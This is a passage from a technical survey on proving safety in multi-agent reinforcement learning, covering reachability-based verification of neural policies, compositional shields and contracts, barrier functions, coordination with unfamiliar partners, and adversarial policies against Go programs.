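1. Define the collision set C, the relative positions that count as a collision. For robots with a radius of 0.5, Dong and colleagues use the square in which both coordinates of p lie between −1 and 1.
2. Define the backprojection set, which contains every relative position from which the two policies can lead into C at the next step.
3. Choose a direction a and find how far the backprojection set extends that way, by solving

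   minimise a · p<sub>t</sub>, subject to X<sub>t</sub> ∈ 𝒳 and p<sub>t+1</sub> ∈ C

4. If the minimum is b, every point of the backprojection set satisfies a · p ≥ b. This gives one side, or facet, of a polygon.
5. Repeat for the other directions and intersect the results. The polygon contains the whole backprojection set.
6. Check whether the polygon lies inside C.

In step 3, X<sub>t</sub> is the joint state of all the robots and 𝒳 is the set of joint states that the analysis allows. The program also contains the robots' equations of motion and both networks, which together determine p<sub>t+1</sub>. It is a mixed-integer linear program, which means that some of its variables must be whole numbers. Those variables are on-off switches, one for each ReLU unit whose state isn't already certain. Two networks with two layers of 20 units each have up to 80 switches, or about 10<sup>24</sup>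 combinations, although solvers can usually rule out most combinations without trying them.

Passing step 6 proves safety at every later step, by induction. If the polygon lies inside C and the robots are not colliding, their relative position is outside C and therefore outside the polygon. No position outside the polygon leads into C, so the robots aren't colliding at the next step either, and the same argument applies to each step after that.

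The induction also needs the joint state to stay in 𝒳. Dong and colleagues assume this at each step but do not prove it. For example, if 𝒳 is a 10 by 10 area and a robot drives out of it, the proof no longer applies.

With the stationary robot, the polygon lay inside the collision set, so the two robots can collide only if they start in collision. This is the only pair the paper reports as proved safe from every non-colliding start.

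### Failures that sampling missed

In their main test, Dong and colleagues trained a network for each of two moving robots to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles (RVO), a hand-written collision-avoidance algorithm, using a million examples. The networks imitated RVO closely, with a mean squared error of 0.001. The robots' goals were at (9, 5) and (5, 9), and each robot's position was known only to within 0.5 units in each direction.

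ReBAR took about 11 seconds to show that the pair could not be certified. Most of the unsafe positions had robot 2 to the lower right of robot 1, where the routes to the two goals tend to cross. The polygon extended beyond the unsafe positions that two million random simulations had found.

That extra area doesn't prove much by itself, because an enclosing polygon can always include safe positions. But the program in step 3 represents both networks exactly, so for each side of the polygon the solver returns a joint state from which the modelled robots do collide, given some measurement error within the limits. If that side lies beyond all the sampled failures, the simulations missed a real failure. However, the robots may never reach that state from their usual starting positions.

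Dong and colleagues also worked backwards for up to five steps, using each polygon as the collision set for the step before. This gives earlier warning, but a state that leads into the second polygon may never lead to a collision, because the first polygon was already too large.

A pair that fails the proof can still use the polygon while running. At each step, a small linear program checks whether the robots' possible positions overlap it. The program contains no neural networks, so it takes only about 1.4 milliseconds. The next step is safe if there is no overlap. An overlap means a collision may be possible, but the check doesn't provide a way to avoid it.

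### Ten robots, 45 pairs

For larger teams, ReBAR checks every pair of robots. In tests with two to ten robots, this took between 202 and 322 seconds per pair. Ten robots form 45 pairs, so checking them one after another at 322 seconds each would take about four hours. The checks are independent, so with enough computers they could all finish in minutes.

Dong and colleagues trained these networks to imitate a steering rule, not to avoid one another. The polygons correctly enclosed the unsafe positions that sampling had found, but no team of ten passed the safety test. The experiment therefore shows that the computation is feasible at this size, but not whether ReBAR could certify a team of ten that does avoid collisions.

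As with Farooq and Iqbal's drones, checking every pair of robots covers every possible collision. The calculation for each pair must also include the states of the other eight robots, because each network takes the joint state of the whole team as input. The program lets those eight states range freely over 𝒳 and leaves out the policies of those robots. If every pair passes, the team is safe, because the proof for each pair covers anything the other robots might do. This method therefore can't hide a danger in the way that Farooq and Iqbal's random model of the neighbours could.

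The drawback is more false alarms. Suppose the north robot swerves into the east robot's path only when a third robot is close on its other side, and the third robot's policy never takes it there. The solver will still find that arrangement and report the pair as unsafe. It may even place several of the other robots on top of one another. The induction already assumes that no pair is colliding at the current step, so the program could exclude states in which other pairs overlap without weakening the proof. However, this would add switches for every pair and make the program take longer to solve.

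Some team properties can't be verified by checking robots in pairs. For example, a larger crossing might have four approaches, with robots from opposite directions able to pass each other and every robot giving way to the one on its right. Any two or three robots get through, because at least one of them has nobody on its right. If four arrive together, one from each approach, each waits for another and none ever moves. Checking every pair, or even every group of three, would miss this deadlock.

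Deadlock is a failure of liveness, which Garg and colleagues define as the requirement that something good eventually happens, such as every robot reaching its goal. ReBAR doesn't address liveness, and it can't check connectivity, which is a safety property but depends on the whole team.

### What the model leaves out

ReBAR's guarantee applies to robots with known linear equations of motion, controlled by feedforward ReLU networks. Each network must also receive the whole team's state, with a bounded error, but networks in a decentralised team usually don't. Dong and colleagues leave decentralised observation and other activation functions to future work. Transformers pose a further problem because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, attention and softmax aren't piecewise linear.

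The proof also covers only the model's discrete time steps, so robots could still collide between steps. In the RVO test, a robot can move one unit per step in each direction, which equals its diameter. Suppose the relative position changes in one step from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1), both outside the collision set. If the robots move in straight lines, their centres are only 0.78 units apart halfway through the step, so robots with a radius of 0.5 overlap. Shorter steps or a larger collision set would fix this, though the larger set would make the robots harder to certify.

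Momentum is another difficulty because the polygon describes only positions. In a second test, the networks controlled acceleration instead of velocity, with a limit of 2 in each direction. If 𝒳 includes two robots 1.5 units apart and closing head-on at 3 units per step, they will be only 0.5 units apart at the next step even if both brake fully. That counts as a collision, so no policy could pass the containment test with such a 𝒳. Engineers would have to limit the speeds in 𝒳 and then show that the robots respect those limits, or compute sets that include velocity. Dong and colleagues report a calculation time of 9.7 seconds for this second model, but no certificate.

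### Vehicles in a line

Forward reachability is still useful when the agents have no choice of routes. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, tested it on a platoon in which each vehicle tries to keep a fixed distance from the one in front. The vehicles have no obstacle to pass on the left or right, so a convex set can fit their possible states well. Each vehicle's state includes the error in its distance to the vehicle ahead, so bounding this error is enough to rule out a collision with that vehicle.

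The method starts with a box for each vehicle, which gives a range for its distance error, velocity and acceleration. To compute a vehicle's box at the next step, it uses only that vehicle's current box and the box of the vehicle ahead. It solves a series of semidefinite programs, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, to find limits that hold for every state in the two boxes. Treating the whole platoon as one large system gave the same limits but took far longer:

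| Vehicles | One vehicle at a time (seconds) | Whole platoon at once (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 75.4 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 562.9 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 3,636.6 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 41,025.1 |

For five vehicles, the times are 21 seconds and more than 11 hours. Gates and colleagues also analysed a nine-vehicle platoon over five steps of 0.1 seconds each, and a four-area power network over three steps of one second each. They extended the method to models with uncertain matrices and tested this on the platoon with 1% uncertainty.

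The networks had two hidden layers of 10 or 15 units. They were trained to imitate model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan ahead, rather than by reinforcement learning. For the platoon, the guarantee ends after half a second, whereas ReBAR's has no time limit when the containment test succeeds.

Separate boxes would not work as well for robots at a crossing. Suppose that, after three ticks, either the north robot or the east robot is in the crossing, but never both. Each robot's box has to include the crossing, so the two boxes overlap, and they don't show that the robots are there in different runs.

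### When only perception is neural

In the methods above, the networks choose the actions. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) uses networks only for perception and conventional, symbolic methods for decisions. Its model has two agents in a continuous environment. Each agent uses a network to classify its surroundings as one of finitely many percepts. At the crossing, the network might label the camera image "clear" or "occupied", and a strategy would then use that label to choose Go or Wait.

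The two agents act at the same time and have opposite goals. An algorithm alternates between improving each agent's strategy to find how well each can do against the other. It produces a strategy for the north robot and a bound on how badly that robot could do against the worst-case east robot. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) defines the model for any number of players, and *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) studies equilibria over a limited number of steps.

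This approach accounts for the perception network's errors, because every decision depends on the label the network produces. But it finds new strategies instead of checking existing ones, so engineers with two policies trained by MARL would have to replace the decision-making part of each network before they could use the result.

### Recurrent policies trained by reinforcement learning

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) comes closest to verifying the original policies of a MARL team. Its method covers several agents with recurrent networks, each acting on its own observations. The environment can be non-deterministic, meaning that several next states may be possible, with no probabilities attached. A proof must hold for all of them, so the method can show that an event never happens, but not that it happens with probability at most 1%.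 The properties it checks are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can describe both safety and progress.

For a property with a time limit, the exact version of the method writes the equations for the environment and all the networks once for each step, and links each network's hidden state from one step to the next. Because the hidden states start from specified values, the program contains only hidden states that some modelled history can produce. The number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps, but the worst-case search time grows exponentially.

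A faster version passes ranges of values from step to step, but the ranges can grow too wide. In the paper's small example, a recurrent network's output is always exactly 0, but the ranges allow values up to 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. Checking that the output never exceeds 2 therefore succeeds after two steps but is inconclusive after three, where the exact version still proves the bound. Hosseini and colleagues combine the two versions. They use the ranges to identify ReLU units that are always on or always off, then remove those switches from the exact program. On a simulated lunar lander controlled by one agent, this cut the time for a ten-step check from 1,392 seconds to 396.

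Properties without a time limit need another approach. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide all of them. Their program searches for an inductive invariant, a set that contains every starting state and that no run can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe forever. ReBAR's containment test uses the same idea, with the set of all non-colliding states as the invariant. Hosseini and colleagues' program can find other invariants, including ones that limit the hidden states. It proved that one recurrent policy keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely, with each check taking less than 12 seconds. For another policy, two of the four checks reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

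The test with several agents was much more limited. It used Simple Spread, a game in which agents try to cover landmarks without colliding. The test had two or four agents, whose networks each had two recurrent layers of eight units, and the formulas had time limits of up to nine steps. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the time limit. Although the method allows partial observation, each agent in this test received the positions of all the agents and landmarks. The results apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the game's dynamics, which are non-linear.

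Both properties in this test were about reaching landmarks, not avoiding collisions. The first formula requires the first agent to reach a landmark within t steps and then stay at one for t steps. The second requires that, throughout the first t steps, the agent is at most t steps from its next visit to a landmark. According to the paper, the agents satisfied the first formula and violated the second. This is impossible when t is at least 1, because any agent that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The paper describes the two formulas in the opposite order, so the results may be mislabeled.

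Collision avoidance would be easy to state in this framework, since ReBAR defines two robots as overlapping when a few linear inequalities hold. An obvious next experiment would be to use MARL to train a small team of recurrent agents with only local observations, then try to prove that no two ever collide. Hosseini and colleagues' method could represent such a team, but their largest experiment gives little reason to expect an answer for more than a few agents over a few steps.

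## Can each agent be held to a local contract that makes the group safe?

The direct proofs in the previous section cover a few small networks over a few steps. An engineer can avoid analysing the networks by adding a shield, a component that blocks any action that could violate a safety property. If the north robot's network chooses Go at a dangerous moment, the shield makes the robot Wait.

### How a shield decides what to block

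A program builds the shield from a finite model of the environment and a list of unsafe states, without using the networks:

1. Start with every state that is not unsafe.
2. Delete each state in which every available action could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes all stay in the set.

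The deletions matter because in some states failure is unavoidable even though it hasn't happened yet. For example, a robot moving too fast to stop before the crossing may not have collided with anything, but none of its actions is safe.

This procedure ignores probabilities, so an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a likely one. But the system never reaches an unsafe state if it starts in the remaining set and the model includes everything that can happen. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) adds that such a shield interferes as little as possible, because it never blocks an agent that already satisfies the property. Practical δ-shields allow some risk and assess each decision locally. According to the same paper, they don't guarantee any safety. In the crossing, for example, a risk of 1% per tick added up to 5.3% per encounter.

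A central shield for a team of robots can treat the joint action as a single choice. It then needs every robot's proposed action before any of them moves, and the computation needed to build it grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Local permissions at the crossing

At the crossing, the safe joint actions are (Wait, Wait), (Wait, Go) and (Go, Wait), with the north robot's action listed first. A central shield allows all three. If the robots can't communicate, each needs its own list of permitted actions, and only one list can include Go, as with the earlier separate rules for each robot.

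Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same example to show what cautious local permissions cost:

| Arrangement | North may | East may | Safe joint actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | Go if east Waits | Go if north Waits | 3 |
| Each robot allows for any partner | Wait | Wait | 1 |
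| East promises to Wait | Wait or Go | Wait | 2 |
| North promises to Wait | Wait | Wait or Go | 2 |

The loss grows with the size of the team. If ten robots share a crossing with room for one, 11 joint actions are safe, because either no robot Goes or exactly one does. Independent permissions can keep at most two of these 11 actions.

Someone also has to decide which robot gets priority. Adalat and colleagues describe an earlier method by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis that starts from one safe joint action and adds permissions one at a time, as long as every resulting combination is safe. Starting from (Wait, Wait), the method can add Go for the north robot or the east robot but not both, so the robot it considers first gets priority.

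Shared information allows a fairer arrangement. With synchronised clocks, the north robot's contract could allow it to Go only on even ticks, and the east robot's only on odd ones. Both robots get across, though a robot that reaches an empty crossing on the wrong tick loses one tick. Cameras could avoid that delay if the east robot's contract required it to Wait only when the north robot is there. But in fog, the east robot would have to Wait whenever it couldn't be sure the other lane was empty.

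### Promises in a fixed order

These arrangements are assume-guarantee contracts, in which each agent must keep its promise if the others keep theirs. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits the method to Pnueli, who used it to check large systems one component at a time. The usual notation is ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩, meaning that component C guarantees G if assumption A holds. At the crossing, the east robot can guarantee "always Wait" without assuming anything, and the north robot can guarantee "no collision" if it assumes the east robot will keep that promise.

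*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) applies this idea to shields. Its main example is a line of ten cars in which a random process drives the front car and nine agents drive the rest. Each agent must keep the gap to the car ahead above 0 and below 200 metres. Most agents can't guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit them. Two cars that collide come to a halt, and a halted car can't prevent a further collision with the car in front.

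Numbering the agents from the back avoids circular reasoning, because each car then relies only on cars behind it. The last car relies on no other car, the next one assumes that the last won't hit it, and so on up the line. Each shield needs to consider only two speeds and one gap.

Local shields are much faster to compute than a central one. For three cars, the program had completed less than 3% of a central shield after 12 hours. With the maximum gap cut to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local ones took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use copies of it.

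Brorholt and colleagues observed no safety violations in the shielded line of ten cars. They trained the agents from front to back, so that each learned behind the finished policies of the cars ahead. They scored each 100-second run by summing the gaps between cars, with lower scores being better. The best trained agents scored 26,435 with the shield, compared with 71,871 for random shielded driving. Without a shield, the standard MARL algorithm MAPPO often scored above 100,000 because of penalties for unsafe gaps. Its best policy scored 16,854, but it followed so closely that it risked a crash. Some of the difference between the two best scores is therefore due to the shield keeping the cars at safe distances, although the learning methods also differed.

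A second test used a chemical plant with ten production units, each controlled by an agent that saw only its own tank and a timer. No tank was allowed to overflow, and the two tanks that supplied consumers were not allowed to run dry. One of those two could be guaranteed not to run dry only if the units that fed it had the same guarantee, so Brorholt and colleagues added that guarantee for every unit. Computing the shields took less than a second. The best shielded team had a cost of 172, compared with 291 for MAPPO.

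### Promises that depend on one another

An ordered contract is not always possible. Suppose the north robot's contract requires it to avoid a collision only if the east robot does, and vice versa. If they collide, neither has violated its contract, because neither robot met the condition in the other's contract. Brorholt and colleagues require an order because circular reasoning like this is generally unsound.

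Agents' promises can safely depend on one another if each depends only on what happened at earlier ticks. All the promises must hold at the start, and each agent must keep its promise at the next tick if every agent has kept its promise so far. If a promise were ever broken, there would be an earliest tick at which this happened. Every promise held before that tick, so every agent must have kept its promise at that tick too, which is a contradiction. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which applies such reasoning to computer networks, cites 1981 work by Misra and Chandy that justified circular rules by induction over time.

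The argument works only if there is a first tick at which something goes wrong. A broken safety promise has such a tick, but a broken promise of progress may not. If each robot promises to cross eventually provided the other does, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

Safety promises can also fail to keep the group safe if engineers ignore the initial state. Suppose each robot promises not to enter the crossing if the other was there at the previous tick. If both robots start there, they have already collided, even though neither has broken its promise.

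Simultaneous actions cause a different failure. If each robot may Go whenever the other Waits at the same tick, each may assume the other will Wait, and both Go. The induction shows that each robot's partner has kept its promises so far, but not what the partner is doing now. Brorholt and colleagues give an equivalent example with two agents that each see and control one bit, where only (1, 1) is unsafe. A naive local shield accepts the value 1 because it occurs in the safe state (1, 0), so both agents may switch to 1 at the same time. Their method therefore accepts a local observation only if every full state that matches it is safe.

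### Searching for a contract

Adalat and colleagues allow circular promises and let a program search for them. For each candidate contract, the program works as follows:

1. It checks that the agents' promises together imply the team's safety property.
2. It turns each promise into a small automaton that enters a bad state once the promise is broken beyond repair.
3. It combines the environment's states with those of the automata. It then repeatedly deletes combinations that are bad or that offer no safe set of local permissions. A set is safe only if every joint action it allows leads to a remaining combination.
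4. It accepts the contract if the initial state survives.

Step 3 handles simultaneous actions because it checks every combination of the agents' permitted actions. Step 4 handles the initial state. At run time, each agent needs only its own list of permitted actions, but it must be able to work out that list from what it has observed.

In the Pressure Plate benchmark, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to a goal. Until it reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back. If the other two might leave their plates at any time, the runner can stay safe only by keeping out of the doorways, so it never reaches the goal. A contract commits the other two to staying on their plates, so the runner can go through.

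The tests covered six benchmarks, including small railway, warehouse and foraging tasks. In three of them, no ordinary local shield could enforce the chosen property. In the others, teams with contracts earned more reward than teams with ordinary shields, and nearly as much as a shielded central controller that chose every agent's action. Adalat and colleagues report the rewards as learning curves from three runs per setting, without final numbers.

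The search depends heavily on the propositions that people supply. Some, such as "this agent has not abandoned its plate" and "this robot gives way in the queue", already describe much of the required coordination. The search accepted one of only two candidate contracts in Pressure Plate and 337 of 4,097 in the railway task. During training, another program chooses among the accepted contracts by the reward they bring, and changes contracts only between episodes.

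The calculation in step 3 also covers the joint state of the whole team. The contracts remove the need for communication at run time, but the number of joint states still grows exponentially. The tests used at most three agents, whereas Brorholt and colleagues' local calculations handled ten.

### Contracts for getting a job done

A contract can also require an agent to complete a task. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) study teams whose members have different abilities. In their example, a knight, a rook and a king move through a maze as they would in chess, and press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. An engineer describes the task as an automaton, and a program splits it into one contract per event, such as pressing the blue plate. Each contract sets a time limit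 and a required probability of success.

The contracts don't name an agent, so the program can reassign jobs during training. When the king succeeded at the first yellow plate in only 1% of tests, the program switched to another route through the maze. The final plan had six events, each with an estimated success probability between 0.98 and 1.00. Multiplying these gives about 0.96 for the whole task.

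The teams completed all 250 final tests in each of three other benchmarks, with 50 tests for each of five training runs. At 95% confidence, the average failure rate could still be up to about 1.2%. In a small timing test, the compared methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train.

Klukas and Neary say that their estimated probabilities are not certified. A contract requires its success probability to hold from the worst possible starting state, but the tests sample starting states. They also use only 128 episodes per policy. Even if all 128 succeeded, that would show only that the average success probability is at least 97.7% at 95% confidence, while the required values in the maze ranged from 97% to 100%.

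The method also avoids most of the problem at the crossing because it carries out one event at a time and assumes that idle agents don't interfere. In the maze, agents can share a cell, so they can't collide. If the crossing robots took turns like this and an idle robot never blocked the road, they would need no contract about collisions.

The three methods therefore make different kinds of promises and rely on different models:

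| | Brorholt and colleagues | Adalat and colleagues | Klukas and Neary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the tests | 9 cars, 10 production units | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Source of the contract | Engineers write the promises and their order | A program combines propositions chosen by engineers | A program splits up an engineer's description of the task |
| What must be correct | A finite model of all possible transitions | A finite joint model and the truth of every proposition in it | The task description, the event labels and the assumption about idle agents |
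| Safety violations | None observed in the shielded line of cars | Impossible in the model, by proof | Not reported separately |
| Reward or success | Best costs of 26,435 and 172 | Close to a central shielded controller where ordinary shields exist | 100% of final tests completed |

### Barrier functions for large teams

Shields like these need finite models. For robots in continuous space, engineers can use a control barrier function h, which gives each state x a number. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the set in which the robots should stay, and the function must satisfy

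sup<sub>u</sub> [ ∇h(x) · F(x, u) + α(h(x)) ] ≥ 0 for every state x

F(x, u) describes how the state changes under control u, so the first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0. The condition requires that there is always a control that keeps h from falling faster than α(h). At the boundary, where h = 0, that control keeps h from falling.

Suppose two robots on a straight road must stay at least 1 metre apart. Let h be their distance minus 1, and let α(h) = h. At a distance of 3 metres, they may approach each other at up to 2 metres per second. At 1.5 metres, the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at 1 metre they must stop approaching. These limits work if the robots can change speed instantly. Robots with momentum need an h that also accounts for braking distance, which is harder to find.

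Engineers usually assign a barrier function to each pair of robots. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) point out in *GCBF+* that there may then be no control that satisfies every pair's condition at once. For example, a robot may be unable to move away from the one in front without getting too close to the one behind.

GCBF+ instead learns one function that takes in a robot's whole neighbourhood, using a graph neural network to combine information from any number of nearby robots and obstacles. Every robot uses the same network, so engineers can add robots without retraining. Zhang and colleagues trained it with 8 robots and tested it with more than 1,000. They also proved that any function satisfying their graph-based conditions guarantees safety for a team of any size.

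*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), which introduced the earlier version, notes that the constraint on one robot's control depends on its neighbours' controls. A robot therefore still needs its neighbours to act suitably at the same moment in order to satisfy the condition.

The proof requires a function that satisfies the conditions everywhere, but training only penalises violations in sampled states. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) states that nobody verified the learned function in GCBF+ or in similar earlier work. The success with 1,000 robots is therefore experimental evidence rather than proof. In complex environments with nonlinear dynamics, GCBF+ had a success rate of just over 55%, compared with less than 10% for the earlier version. Success also requires robots to reach their goals,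 so a failure isn't necessarily a collision.

Garg and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey. They say shielding guarantees safety in theory and in practice, while learned certificates guarantee it only in theory. Both methods need known dynamics.

Engineers can try to verify a barrier function after training. Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, treat the learned function as a candidate and look for a set of states that the system provably never leaves. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) propagates bounds through the network and can check larger networks than methods based on logical solvers. Graph networks are harder to verify because a proof would have to cover every number and arrangement of neighbours a robot might meet.

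### Safe behaviour from an unsafe policy

A shield makes the combined system safe, but it doesn't show that the policy is safe or explain its choices. Suppose the north robot's network gives Go a probability of 0.9 when the east robot is approaching. The shield removes Go from the available actions, so the robot always Waits. A summary based on recorded runs would describe a robot that gives way, although it would usually choose Go without the shield.

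Training with the shield may not change this preference, because the shield blocks the action before the robot can collide and receive the penalty that would teach it to Wait. Engineers can find such preferences by recording how much probability the network gives to blocked actions. They could also run the network without its shield in a simulator, as El Mqirmi and colleagues did in their final tests.

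When ReBAR's proof succeeds, it applies to the networks themselves, so the robots need no extra component when they run. But any change to a network requires a new proof. A shield's proof doesn't depend on the networks, so engineers can retrain or replace them without redoing it. The shield's proof holds only while the environment matches the model and every robot keeps its part of the contract.

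## Do explanations and guarantees survive a change of partners?

Suppose two companies each train a pair of robots for the same crossing. The first pair learns that north goes first, and the second learns that east goes first. Each pair is safe, and a model checker can prove it. If the first pair's east robot breaks down and someone replaces it with the second company's, both robots expect to go first and they collide. The opposite exchange leaves both robots waiting:

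| | East robot from pair 1 | East robot from pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **North robot from pair 1** | North crosses first | Collision |
| **North robot from pair 2** | Both wait forever | East crosses first |

Each proof modeled a particular partner as part of the environment, so neither covers the new pair. An explanation such as "north goes here because east waits" no longer holds either. A contract is more useful because it states what any partner must do. If it requires the east robot to Wait, an engineer can check the replacement before installing it and reject it if it fails.

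Partner shift is a change in the other agents between training or testing and deployment. It also happens when engineers retrain one robot or a person takes over a robot's job. Most research on cooperative MARL has assumed that conditions stay fixed (Yuan et al., *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*, 2023).

### Conventions that only one team knows

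In zero-shot coordination, agents must cooperate with partners they have never met, without any practice. Designers agree on a learning rule but train their agents separately, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes, and then agents from different training runs work together. This is cross-play. Self-play pairs each agent with the partners it trained with, which are often copies of itself. For two separately trained pairs π and ρ, the cross-play score is

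XP(π, ρ) = ½ [ J(π<sub>1</sub>, ρ<sub>2</sub>) + J(ρ<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>) ]

where J is the expected total reward. If the crossing robots get one point for each robot that crosses and lose ten for a collision, both pairs score 2 in self-play, but their cross-play score is ½ (−10 + 0) = −5.

Self-play gives a training algorithm no basis for choosing between conventions that work equally well. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn at random to swerve left or right, and so crash half the time when they meet a robot from another training run. If each training run for the crossing is equally likely to produce either convention, robots from separate runs work together half the time, collide a quarter of the time and wait forever a quarter of the time.

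*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with four agents on a 5 by 5 grid. The agents start in the central cell and earn the most when each reaches a different one of four goals. Any of the 24 ways to assign agents to goals works if all four agents follow it. Agents trained with IPPO, a standard algorithm, scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with partners from other training runs.

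How much agents' scores drop with new partners varies greatly from task to task, and self-play scores don't predict it. In the cooking game Overcooked, IPPO agents playing with copies of themselves scored 253 in one kitchen and 287 in another. With new partners, they scored 187 in the first and 41 in the second. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports a case in which IPPO agents coped with new teammates about as well as agents that had trained with a rotating set of partners.

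Kang and colleagues reduced the loss by training with more varied partners. Their method penalises some partners for approaching particular states, so those partners have to find other ways to do the task. The final agent then trains with them and with copies of itself. On the grid, it scored 982 with copies and 957 with new partners. The gap was larger in the kitchen that was hardest for the other methods, where it scored 246 with copies and 168 with new partners. In a test with 40 people, the method produced fewer collisions per delivery than any other. These averages are good, but they don't guarantee how an agent will behave with any particular new partner.

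Training in varied surroundings doesn't by itself remove conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents that had trained by self-play with goals in many places. These agents handled new goal positions well but scored lower with new partners. In Overcooked, when similar agents held an onion below a pot, some preferred to move left and others to move up or use the pot. An explanation of one agent's choice would therefore be wrong for another agent trained the same way.

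### A hint with two meanings

The clearest case of an explanation that fails with a new partner comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with the same method, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners, but only 2.52 when paired with one another.

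One agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but a new partner responded to the same hint by playing its second card. An engineer who replaced messages in the first team, as in the tests for positive listening, would correctly find that the hint causes a discard there, but it would be dangerous to assume the same of the new team.

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, removes conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. During training, it randomly relabels the colours for each agent separately, so "the fifth colour means discard" stops working. In a simpler game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but strangers who each pick one of them at random match only one time in nine. Other-Play chooses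 the tenth lever, which strangers can find without prior agreement.

In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with an extra training task. But Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries. Some agents also still developed private conventions, such as using any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

### Opponents that search for a weakness

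New partners cause these failures by accident, but an opponent can learn to cause them. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against fixed policies in games between simulated humanoid robots. The opponents often won without playing the game properly, for example by lying on the ground in a way that made the other robot fall over.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) then attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people. Their adversary won almost every game by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn to carry it out unaided.

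In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already built one of them by adding positions from the attack to the program's training, and the original adversary never beat the resulting program. But after Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the new program, it won 92% of games. The extra training took only 8% of the computing power spent on the defence.

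The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training the program against it, for nine rounds. The final program usually beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the program searched relatively little before each move. With eight times as much search, that attacker won only 4%, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. The attacker from the last round still won 42% even with 128 times as much search. The third defence, a different type of neural network, had the same weakness.

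Later studies give little reason to trust a defence tested only against known attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defences for single agents and tested them against 432 versions of one attack. The versions that worked best against one defence often failed against others, so a fixed set of attackers can make a weak defence look strong. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that robustness collapses when attackers retrain.

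In theory, an exact equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a minimum result against every opponent, but trained networks fall short of this. In a Street Fighter experiment in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two-player training generally made policies harder to exploit, but every one of them eventually lost more than half its games to an opponent trained to exploit it. In cooperative tasks, even an exact equilibrium policy doesn't guarantee a good result with a new partner. For example, "north goes first" and "east goes first" are both equilibria, but the robots can collide if they follow different rules.

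A policy's strength against its training opponents therefore doesn't limit how badly it may do against others. A training score is an average over the situations those opponents produce, and a new opponent can produce different ones. The Go attackers could query the program's network with any input and play it as often as they liked. A robot whose opponents lack this access is harder to attack, but secrecy is weak protection, since the attack transferred to other Go programs.

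### What a robustness certificate covers

Some methods prove that a policy tolerates small changes in what it observes. One of them, policy smoothing, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy sees it. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes how this yields a certificate for a single agent. Suppose the noisy policy completes a run without a collision with probability p. An adversary then alters its observations by a total of at most B, measured as the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. In the standard form of the result, the probability of no collision is still at least

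Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) − B/σ)

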